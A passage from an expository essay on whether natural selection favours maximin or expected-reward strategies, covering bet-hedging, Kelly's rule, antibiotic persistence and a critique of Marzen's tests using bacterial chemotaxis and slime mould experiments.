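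### Shared and individual risks

The specialist grows at its geometric mean because a bad year affects every specialist at once. Suppose instead that each specialist independently has a 20% chance of landing in a bad spot each year. In a large population, about 20% of them will do so every year, and their total number will multiply by about 1.62. The specialist then outgrows the generalist, even if the bad spots are fatal, since 80% of specialists survive and double, which gives a growth factor of 1.6.

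The table shows how common bad luck has to be before the generalist does better.

| Measure of success | Bad luck multiplies numbers by 0.1 | Bad luck is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (individual risk) | 42% | 40% |
| Geometric mean (shared risk) | 17% | Any positive chance |
| Worst case | Any positive chance | Any positive chance |

In small populations, individual risks matter too. Sober imagines two organisms that always have two offspring each, competing with two others that average two. If the competitors all have one offspring or all have three, with equal probability, the steady type's expected share of the next generation is 53%. If each competitor has one or three independently, it is 52%. The population geneticist John Gillespie estimated that individual variation with variance $s^2$ lowers a type's effective number of offspring by about $s^2/N$ in a population of size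 $N$. The corresponding penalty for shared variation is about $s^2/2$, however large the population. (This second estimate works only for small fluctuations. It puts the specialist's growth at 1.33 when 20% of years are bad, instead of 1.10.)

We might therefore expect organisms to be more averse to shared risks than to individual ones. *Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations* (Robson and Samuelson, 2019) describes earlier work by Robson showing that evolution may select for this difference. Evolution may even favour seeking individual risk. If twice as much food let an animal raise four times as many young, an even chance of two portions or none would produce twice as many young on average as one certain portion. In simulations from *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen,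 2019), such risk-taking evolved when individuals' fortunes were only weakly correlated.

A swimming bacterium faces both kinds of risk. An unlucky series of tumbles affects one cell, while the disappearance of a food patch affects all the cells around it. If $V(\pi,e)$ is the average growth factor of cells with response $\pi$ in environment $e$, and $\mu(e)$ is how often that environment occurs, the lineage's long-run growth is

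$$\prod_e V(\pi,e)^{\mu(e)}.$$

Like Wald's rule, this formula averages over chance within each environment before it compares environments. But it then takes a geometric mean where Wald's rule takes the minimum, so a rare environment has little influence unless it is disastrous.

### Bet-hedging

Biologists call a strategy bet-hedging if it raises the geometric mean of fitness but lowers the arithmetic mean. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* distinguishes a conservative form from a diversifying one. The generalist is a conservative bet-hedger when 20% of years are bad. A diversifying lineage would produce some offspring of each type.

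Suppose a fraction $f$ of a lineage's offspring are specialists every year, whatever their parents were. With bad years at 20%, the logarithm of its long-run growth is

$$0.8\ln(1.2+0.8f) + 0.2\ln(1.2-1.1f).$$

This is highest at $f = 0.57$, where the lineage multiplies by 1.34 a year. This mixture grows faster than either pure type, although its arithmetic mean of 1.44 is below the specialist's. Some mixture is best whenever the chance of a bad year is between about 3.5% and 42%. The maximin choice is still generalists alone, because any specialists lower the growth factor in a bad year.

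Diversifying also changes the outcome when a bad year kills every specialist. The best lineage then makes half its offspring specialists and grows by about 1.3 a year. Selection and maximin both rule out a lineage of only specialists, which would die out, but they favour different proportions of specialists in a mixed lineage.

The best mixture resembles a rule that John Kelly published in 1956 for gamblers who bet repeatedly and reinvest their winnings. If they divide all their money among the possible outcomes, they maximise long-run growth by staking on each outcome a share equal to its probability. Putting everything on the most likely outcome maximises expected wealth but eventually leads to ruin.

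We can apply Kelly's rule to the two-site example with the sensor off. Suppose the food is on the left in 80% of generations, and at the same site for everyone in a generation. Individuals that find it leave three offspring, and the rest leave none. If they all go left, the lineage dies out the first time the food is on the right. If each tosses a fair coin, as maximin recommends, a large lineage multiplies by about 1.5 in every generation. If each goes left with probability 0.8, it multiplies by about 1.82 per generation in the long run. They must randomise separately, because a single toss for the whole lineage would send everyone to the same site, and the lineage would die out if the food were at the other one.

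*Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* argues that the geometric mean is more compelling in biology than in finance. An investor has reason to maximise the long-run growth rate only if their utility is logarithmic. In biology, the logarithm comes from reproduction and doesn't depend on anyone's preferences.

### Bacteria that hedge against antibiotics

*Playing it safe* (Fleig and Balasubramanian, 2023) applies Kelly's rule to bacteria that switch at random between a growing form and a drug-resistant form. The environment either is rich in nutrients, where only the growing cells multiply, or contains an antibiotic, which only the resistant cells survive.

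If the nutrient state has probability $p$ and a fraction $f$ of the cells take the growing form, their formula for the long-run growth rate is equivalent to

$$p\ln(2f) + (1-p)\ln\big(2(1-f)\big).$$

This is highest when $f = p$. If nutrients are present 90% of the time, the best population has 10% resistant cells and multiplies by 1.44 at each step. The formula assumes that cells of the right form double and the others leave nothing, as in a bet at even odds. If resistant cells instead survived both states without growing, and growing cells doubled in nutrients, the best resistant share would be 20%. Matching the probabilities is therefore best only for some payoffs, though a mixed population is best in both of these cases.

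The bacteria do not know $p$. In the model, they estimate it from a memory of the last few states. Mistakes in one direction are much worse than in the other. If $p$ is 0.9, using $f = 0.8$ lowers the growth rate by 0.04, but using $f = 0.99$ lowers it by 0.14, and $f = 1$ leads to extinction. Fleig and Balasubramanian therefore recommend biasing the estimate towards one half. With $k$ nutrient states among the last $N$, the population uses

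$$f = \frac{k + N_0/2}{N + N_0},$$

as if it had also seen $N_0$ imaginary states, half of each kind.

Three simulated populations each remembered five states and met the antibiotic once. The population with no bias had seen only nutrients, so it had no resistant cells and died out. The most strongly biased population lost the fewest cells and recovered first, but a moderately biased population later overtook it. A larger $N_0$ is safer but wastes more cells in good times. As $N_0$ grows without limit, the split approaches half and half, and a population split that way has no long-run growth in this model.

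The formula shows how much bias is useful. If $p$ is 0.9 and the cells remember five states, a population with no imaginary observations eventually dies out. One imaginary observation gives a long-run growth factor of 1.38, compared with 1.44 for perfect knowledge, and ten give 1.20.

An even split is also the maximin choice in this model, because it gives a growth factor of 1 in both states. So cells with little information should move part of the way towards maximin, and less so as their memory lengthens. But selection still favours this shift because it improves long-run growth under the true frequencies. Fleig and Balasubramanian report that only between one in a million and one in 100,000 wild *E. coli* cells are resistant, far below one half. If these cells are a hedge, they protect against a rare danger, and the maximin split would not depend on how rare that danger is.

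### Lewontin's proposal

Lewontin brought maximin into evolutionary biology in *Evolution and the theory of games* (1961), long before the work on chemotaxis. He treated a population as a player in a game against nature. He suggested that the best measure of a population's success was its probability of surviving one generation, and he expected natural populations to have strategies corresponding to maximin.

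He applied this to a population with two versions of a gene that responded differently to the environment. In his model, the best arrangement was separate populations, each with a single version, through inbreeding or isolation. A population with both versions did worse, even though individuals with one copy of each had more constant fitness. More constant fitness for individuals may therefore not be best for their population.

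However, survival does not by itself lead to maximin. A population's chance of lasting many generations is the product of its chances of surviving each one. Suppose one strategy gives a 99.9% chance of surviving an ordinary year and 90% in a drought, while another gives 99% in both. The second is better under maximin. But if one year in a hundred is a drought, the first strategy gives about an 82% chance of lasting a century and the second only 37%. The second gives the better chance of lasting a century only if droughts come in more than about 9% of years. Lewontin's measure therefore supports maximin only if we do not know how common droughts are, but selection depends on how common they actually are.

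John Maynard Smith raised a different objection, that Lewontin seems to have assumed selection among groups or species (reported in Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*). Leimar and McNamara say this is partly why biologists no longer treat local adaptation as a game between populations and nature.

The specialist shows why this assumption matters. If 10% of years are bad, specialists spread through a mixed population because they outgrow generalists. Yet three bad years in a row would reduce a thousand specialists to about one, while a population of generalists would keep growing. Selection within a population can therefore make that population more likely to die out. Selection between populations might reverse this, but only if specialist populations died out and were replaced by generalists quickly enough to outweigh the specialists' advantage within each population.

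Even if only survival matters, a population with a worse worst year can be more likely to survive. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals and declined on average. One population's growth factor was 0.8 or 0.75 with equal probability, and another's was 1.2 or 0.5, so both had a geometric mean of about 0.775. After 15 generations, the more variable population was more likely to have survived, although its worst year was much worse. A steadily declining population reliably goes extinct, but one that fluctuates widely may have a run of good years. Okabe and colleagues found that the steadier population could still be less likely to survive when its geometric mean was slightly higher.

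Van Valen, in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, proposed that over short periods selection mostly favours strategies with the best average, and over long periods it mostly favours maximin strategies. Longer periods include rarer disasters, and any lineage alive today has survived every disaster it met, but the effect of a non-fatal disaster on long-run growth still depends on how often it happens.

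### Is low sensitivity a maximin strategy?

Melbinger and Vergassola (2015) made a more recent argument for maximin in *The Impact of Environmental Fluctuations on Evolutionary Fitness Functions*. They modelled two species whose birth rates fluctuate with the environment as they compete for limited resources, and calculated which species was likely to replace the other.

The species with the higher average birth rate usually won when fluctuations were weak, but when they were strong, the species less sensitive to them could win despite a considerably lower average. The more sensitive species' disadvantage did not shrink in larger populations, which is expected for a risk that all individuals share. It was also substantial at levels of fluctuation that this species could have survived alone.

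Melbinger and Vergassola say that reducing sensitivity improves the worst-case outcome, which "corresponds to the MaxiMin strategy". They give bacterial chemotaxis as another example. The comparison works if two types have the same average and there are two equally likely kinds of year, because the less variable type then has both the higher geometric mean and the better worst year.

Natural selection departs from maximin when types differ in their average growth rates. If a type's growth rate fluctuates rapidly around an average $\nu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, its long-run growth rate is about $\nu - \sigma^2/2$. A sensitive type with a standard deviation of 0.2 therefore needs an average advantage of only 0.02 to match a steady one. Maximin allows no such trade-off between average growth and variability. Low sensitivity also does not always mean a better worst case. A type that multiplies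 by 1.5 or 3 each year is more sensitive than one that always multiplies by 1.2, but it does better every year.

Performance in each environment separately can also be a poor guide to performance when they alternate. Ashcroft, Altrock and Galla (2014), in *Fixation in finite populations evolving in fluctuating environments*, found that a new mutant can be more likely to take over a population when the environment switches between two states than when it stays in either. For example, if one state favours the mutant while it is rare and the other favours it once it is common, alternating between them could let it take over when neither state alone would.

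For chemotaxis, how closely selection matches maximin depends on how much a poor response reduces growth. Suppose one response multiplies a lineage by 1.10 in some food profiles and 0.95 in others, while another multiplies it by 1.02 in both. If the profiles are equally common, the first response has a geometric mean of 1.022, so selection favours it, although maximin favours the second. When all the growth factors are close to 1, the geometric mean is almost the same as the arithmetic mean, so selection nearly maximises expected reward. Precise adaptation could still have evolved because it prevents losses in some profiles, but those profiles would have to be common or the losses severe.

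## Telling from behaviour which objective an organism follows

Selection on long-run growth can favour a cautious response, an adventurous one or a mixture, so we cannot tell from evolutionary theory alone whether bacteria are maximiners and have to observe their behaviour. Marzen proposes a way to test this for any organism whose behaviour and sensory states we can measure.

### The reward-rate manifold

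Marzen starts with an organism that maximises expected reward but has a limited memory and limited control over its actions. Let $h$ be its history, $m$ the state of its memory and $a$ its action. The mutual information $I(h;m)$ measures, in bits, how much the memory retains about the past, and $I(m;a)$ measures how closely the action depends on the memory. The organism chooses what to remember and how to act so as to maximise

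$$\mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] - \lambda\,I(h;m) - \beta\,I(m;a),$$

where $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are prices per bit. Solving this for every pair of prices gives the reward-rate manifold, a surface that shows the highest expected reward for each combination of memory and action complexity.

In the two-site example with an even prior, an agent that uses no information earns 0.5, and one that follows the sensor uses one bit and earns 0.75. If its memory is perfect but its actions can carry only half a bit, it can earn 0.695 by following the sensor 89% of the time. When the food is on the left 80% of the time, the surface is flat because the best policy is to always go left, which earns 0.8 and needs no information.

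To test an organism, an experimenter measures its reward and its two information rates, then compares them with the surface. Marzen would call an organism close to the surface a resource-rational reinforcement learner. In the two-site example, a maximin agent follows the sensor whether the food is equally often on each side or on the left 80% of the time. In the first case, the agent is on the surface. In the second, it uses 0.93 bits to get a reward of 0.75, which is 0.05 below the surface.

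Marzen does not test any organism, and the method is not yet ready for such a test. The proposed algorithm becomes unmanageable even for simple POMDPs, and Marzen writes that it needs improvement before anyone can use it with confidence. The paper's only example of a surface, for an agent that tracks a drifting quantity, comes from direct numerical calculation instead. Using mutual information to represent physical limits, such as the number of neurons, is also partly a conjecture, because the theorem that justifies it in simple cases does not cover organisms whose actions affect what they sense next.

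### An error in the maximin calculation

Marzen also wants to place a maximin agent on the same graph. The paper defines its policy as the solution of

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p(s\mid h)}\ \sum_{h,a,s} p(h)\,\pi(a\mid h)\,p(s\mid h)\,R(s,a).$$

Nature here chooses what the agent ought to believe about the hidden state after each history, and nothing restricts its choice. The problem therefore splits into a separate game for each history:

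$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid h)}\ \min_{s}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,R(s,a).$$

This is the matrix game between the agent and nature that we solved earlier by linear programming, and its solution is usually randomised.

The paper's Appendix C reaches a different answer. It correctly states that once the policy is fixed, nature can produce the worst outcome for the agent by putting all the probability on one state. But nature picks that state in response to the policy, and the same state may be the worst after every history. The appendix's conclusion that each history corresponds to its own hidden state, so that the agent may as well see the state directly, therefore does not follow.

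The appendix next argues that the agent's policy must be deterministic for similar reasons. But the agent is maximising the smallest of several linear functions, and the highest point can be where two of them cross, which is a mixture of actions. Finally, the appendix computes

$$\max_g \sum_s p_g(s)\,R(s,g(s)),$$

where $g$ assigns an action to each hidden state and $p_g(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs in the long run under that rule. No minimum remains in this formula. It gives the best average reward of an agent that always knows the state.

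The two-site example shows the size of the error if we switch off the sensor and remove the option of staying put.

| Policy | Reward |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy, worst case | 0 |
| Fair coin, worst case | 0.5 |
| Appendix C's formula | 1 |

The correct maximin value is 0.5. The formula's answer is at least as high as any reward on the manifold, because an agent with imperfect observations cannot do better than one that sees everything. The formula therefore cannot show where a maximin agent would lie.

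Even the correct solution would describe a bacterium poorly. The game is the same after every history, so the agent has no reason to respond to what it observes, whereas *E. coli* does respond to what it senses. In the two-site example, the agent would toss a coin whatever the sensor read and guarantee only 0.5, although following the sensor guarantees 0.75. Marzen acknowledges that the real environment may rule out the worst case the formula assumes, and says the paper does not contain the right algorithm for finding a maximiner's strategy.

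Marzen's second definition is better. A "resource-rational maximiner" chooses its memory and its actions from whatever its biology allows, and nature chooses the transition probabilities:

$$\max_{\pi(a\mid m)\in\mathcal{G},\;p(m\mid h)\in\mathcal{F}}\ \ \min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$ are the kinds of memory and action rule that are possible for the organism. Nature can no longer alter how reliable the sensor is, so observations are useful again. The definition still needs a limit on $T$, because if some state gives no reward regardless of what the organism does, nature can send the world there and keep it there, and all policies then have the same guaranteed reward.

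### A simpler test on *E. coli*

Marzen infers from Celani and Vergassola's result that bacteria do not really seek to climb gradients, because other bacteria eat the food and the gradients soon vanish. But by the drift formula given earlier, the precisely adapting response does climb them, and the earlier figure of about 70% of the best possible speed comes from an experiment that measured how well bacteria climb.

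In that experiment, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, carried out a simpler version of Marzen's test, with climbing speed as the reward and one information rate instead of two. They proved that a cell that receives $I$ bits per second about whether it is heading up the gradient has an average climbing speed $v$ of at most

$$v = u\,F\sqrt{\frac{I\ln 2}{12\,D_{\text{rot}}}},$$

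where $u$ and $D_{\text{rot}}$ are the swimming speed and the rate of turning by collisions, as before, and $F$ depends on how often and how sharply the cell tumbles. For a typical cell, $F$ was 0.53.

To measure the information rate, they held hundreds of cells still, changed the attractant concentration by 10% and recorded the activity of CheA, the enzyme that the receptors control. To measure the speed, they tracked swimming cells in shallow gradients. In the steepest of these, where the concentration rose by about 4% every tenth of a millimetre, the figures imply that a cell received 0.035 bits per second and climbed at 1.7 micrometres per second. Across all the gradients, cells climbed at 66% of the highest possible speed, give or take 5 percentage points.

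So *E. coli* comes fairly close to the best average speed for the information it has, which counts against the idea that it isn't trying to climb. But the 66% figure assumes the cell's usual runs and tumbles. With longer runs and complete reorientation at each tumble, $F$ could reach 1, and the best average speed for the same information would be 1.9 times as high. *E. coli* achieves only 35% of that higher limit.

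The frontier also moves if we allow other ways of turning. Betancourt and colleagues maximise average speed minus a penalty on information, much like Marzen's objective, and find that sudden turns emerge even though the objective doesn't consider a worst case. When a cell can't tell left from right and has little information, tumbling is about 1.4 times as fast as steering gradually, but slower than reversing. With more information, right-angle turns become better than either, and with more still, tumbling is best. A strategy that looks crude may therefore be a good way to raise average speed.

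How efficient *E. coli* looks also depends on where the experimenter measures the information. Only about 1% of the information at the cell's surface reaches CheA, so the cell looks far less efficient when the information is measured at the surface. Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that this loss need not make it a poor navigator. A tumbling cell controls only the length of its runs, and random errors lengthen about as many runs as they shorten, so in a shallow gradient these errors hardly affect its average progress. An amoeba that senses the gradient across its body and then picks a direction is more vulnerable, because any error in the estimate sends it off course. The derivation assumes small, independent errors, and the result may not hold in steep gradients.

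More generally, the information an organism gains is a poor measure of the food it gathers. *Information Maximization Fails to Maximize Expected Utility in a Simple Foraging Model* (Agarwala, Chiel and Thomas, 2018) compared three creatures searching for a food source that wandered around a ring. One always moved so as to learn most about the source's position, another went to the likeliest position, and a third combined the two strategies. The first creature always had the most information on average, but each of the three gathered the most food over some range of the source's mobility. An organism's distance from the frontier is therefore more meaningful when measured in reward than in bits.

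None of this establishes that *E. coli* maximises expected reward. A maximin policy can also do well in a steady gradient, and the maximin tumbling threshold we calculated earlier gave a speed only 4% below the best. The missing third could come from noise between CheA and the motors, the time the cell needs to compare concentrations, or a compromise between climbing and staying near food.

### Must simple organisms assume the worst?

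Marzen conjectures that simple organisms use maximin because they lack a theory of mind, the ability to understand that other creatures have desires of their own. An organism that understands its competitors can exploit them to maximise its expected reward. Without that understanding, it has to treat its environment as hostile. Marzen expects a sharp transition from maximin to expected reward as organisms become more complex, and suggests looking for something like mirror neurons, which are active both when an animal acts and when it watches another animal do the same thing. Marzen also considers the possibility that complex organisms use maximin too, and that experimenters have studied them only where the two objectives lead to similar behaviour.

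The conjecture overstates what an expected-reward agent needs to know. If competitors eat most patches of food within a minute, an organism can respond to how often this happens without understanding why. The two-site agent needs to know how often the food is on the left, but not who put it there. Evolution can build such frequencies into an inherited response, and some organisms without brains can estimate them during their lives.

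One such organism is the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a single large cell with many nuclei and no neurons. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave it a two-armed bandit problem, in which an agent must sample two options to find out which gives more reward. They placed each cell between two strips of 31 small agar blocks, some of which contained oats. The better strip had 8 food blocks to the other's 4, 16 to 8, or 16 to 11, spaced either evenly or at random.

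When the strips were equally good, the cells explored both equally. When one was better, they explored both for roughly 7 to 12 blocks and then usually committed to the better one. They reached the end of the better strip first significantly more often than chance in every version, including one in which the strips had the same number of food blocks and differed only in the amount of food.

Reid and colleagues compared the cells' movements with ten possible rules. The best fit was to move right with probability

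$$\frac{A_R}{A_L + A_R},$$

where $A_R$ and $A_L$ are the numbers of food blocks found so far on the right and left, plus one each. After finding five on the right and two on the left, for example, a cell would move right with probability 2/3. A rule based on smelling the next block fitted poorly, so the cells were using their past experience. The researchers tested each cell only once and credit evolution with the rule.

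This is good evidence against Marzen's reason for expecting maximin, because a cell that cannot model anybody still based its moves on how often it had found food. It also rules out the version of maximin in which nature can choose any belief after any history, since an agent following that version would keep dividing its moves evenly whatever it found. It does not rule out Wald's version, because a maximin agent that knows one strip is better, but not which, will also explore and then commit, as the agent in the repeated two-site problem did. The slime mould's rule does not exactly maximise expected reward either, which never requires randomising, but Reid and colleagues found that it performs well compared with the best possible rule.

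Simulations show that chemotaxis can also arise from maximising expected reward alone. Tovazzi, Muñoz-Gil and Caraglio (2025), in *Run-and-Tumble Particles Learning Chemotaxis*, trained simulated swimmers that earned a reward only when they found a target within a time limit. At first about 0.6% succeeded. After a million attempts, swimmers that could sense only their distance from the target succeeded about 20% of the time and were still improving. Swimmers that could also sense whether they had just moved closer reached about 94% in half as many attempts. They learned to prolong runs that brought them closer and cut short the others, as *E. coli* does.

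These swimmers had no model of other agents and no worst case to guard against, so the basic strategy of chemotaxis is not evidence that an organism follows maximin. But the simulations do not explain precise adaptation, because the better swimmers were given the comparison between present and past concentrations and so could not learn how to weight older ones, and because their target never moved.

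Two other simulations are less informative because the researchers built *E. coli*'s behaviour into the reward. In *Run-and-tumble chemotaxis using reinforcement learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2025), the agent is penalised for continuing when the concentration has fallen and for turning back when it has risen. It learns to gather near the peaks, but this is close to what the penalties already require. A follow-up, *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (Pramanik, Mishra and Chatterjee, 2026), simulates an agent that releases attractant and so changes its own environment. This agent finds the peaks faster than a similar one that does not learn. Its penalties are based on *E. coli*'s measured response, whose two lobes cancel, so the simulation cannot explain why they cancel.

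### Why one environment is not enough

Suppose we watch an organism follow the sensor when the food is equally often on each side. A maximin agent would do this, but so would an expected-reward agent with any prior from 0.25 to 0.75. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, states more generally that someone who follows Wald's approach, even with the minimax rule, always chooses as if they were maximising expected utility, though they may not have those preferences.

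An organism's position relative to the reward-rate manifold does not always show which objective it follows. If the true state frequencies happen to be least favourable, a maximin agent will lie on the manifold and look like a reinforcement learner. An organism below the manifold may still be maximising expected reward, but with a mistaken prior, or for a reward different from the one the experimenter measured. To separate the two objectives, we need to change how often each state occurs without changing which states are possible, and give the organism time to learn the new frequencies.

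### A test with two sites

The two-site example can be run as an experiment in which the organism chooses between two sites over many trials and finds out each time where the food was. A cue serves as the sensor. The table compares an expected-reward agent that has learned the frequencies with an agent that always judges each choice by its worst case over the two positions of the food.

| Food on the left | Cue correct | Expected-reward learner | Average reward | Maximin agent | Average reward |
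|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | Follows the cue | 0.75 | Follows the cue | 0.75 |
| 90% | 75% | Always goes left | 0.90 | Follows the cue | 0.75 |
| 10% | 75% | Always goes right | 0.90 | Follows the cue | 0.75 |
| 90% | 95% | Follows the cue | 0.95 | Follows the cue | 0.95 |

The first condition tests whether the organism can use the cue. In the second, the two agents differ only when the cue points right, which happens in 30% of trials. The food is on the left in three quarters of those trials, so the learner goes left and the maximin agent goes right. The third condition tests for a simple preference for the left, and the fourth tests whether the organism has just lost interest in the cue.

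An organism that stops using the cue in the second and third conditions and returns to it in the fourth is not a maximin agent of this kind. One that always follows the cue is harder to interpret, because it may have a fixed reflex or be unable to keep track of frequencies. The earlier sensor, which was right 90% of the time on the left and 60% on the right, would help tell a maximin agent from these. With that sensor, a maximin agent goes right on 3/13 of its "left" readings and always follows its "right" readings, however often the food is on each side. A reflex would not produce this pattern, and maximising expected reward could do so only under the one prior at which both responses to a left cue are equally good.

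How quickly the organism changes its behaviour would also be informative. A learner that starts with no view about the frequency needs about four typical trials at 90% before its estimate passes 75%, and after 40 trials the chance that its estimate is still too low is about 0.5%. A more cautious agent that assumes the worst case within a standard 95% confidence interval for the frequency would switch only after about 30 trials. This agent also uses maximin, but its uncertainty set shrinks as it learns, so an experimenter who recorded only its final behaviour would mistake it for an expected-reward learner.

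Biologists have run a similar experiment on blue jays. McLinn and Stephens (2006), in *What makes information valuable*, varied how often each of two options led to food and how reliably a signal indicated the right one. Under their model, an animal should follow the signal only when it is more reliable than always choosing the more common option, which is the learner's rule in the table. The jays roughly followed this rule, but when they departed from it, they relied too much on the more common option and sometimes ignored a signal that would have helped them. A maximin agent would instead have followed the signal even when choosing the more common option would have been better.

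Jays have brains, so this result does not test Marzen's conjecture about simple organisms. The slime mould is a better candidate, but each cell would have to face many trials, and Reid and colleagues did not test whether a cell can learn from one trial to the next.

A bacterium's response to attractant is largely inherited, so *E. coli* would have to learn through selection over many generations. The experimenter would need to draw the food's position separately for each cell. If all the cells in a generation faced the same position and those that missed the food left no offspring, selection would favour bet-hedging, as it did without a sensor. With food on the left in 90% of generations and a cue that is correct 75% of the time, a lineage that can mix the learner's policy with the maximin one grows fastest if 60% of its cells always go left and the rest follow the cue. An experimenter might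 mistake the 40% that follow the cue for maximiners, although selection kept them only because they raised the lineage's long-run growth.
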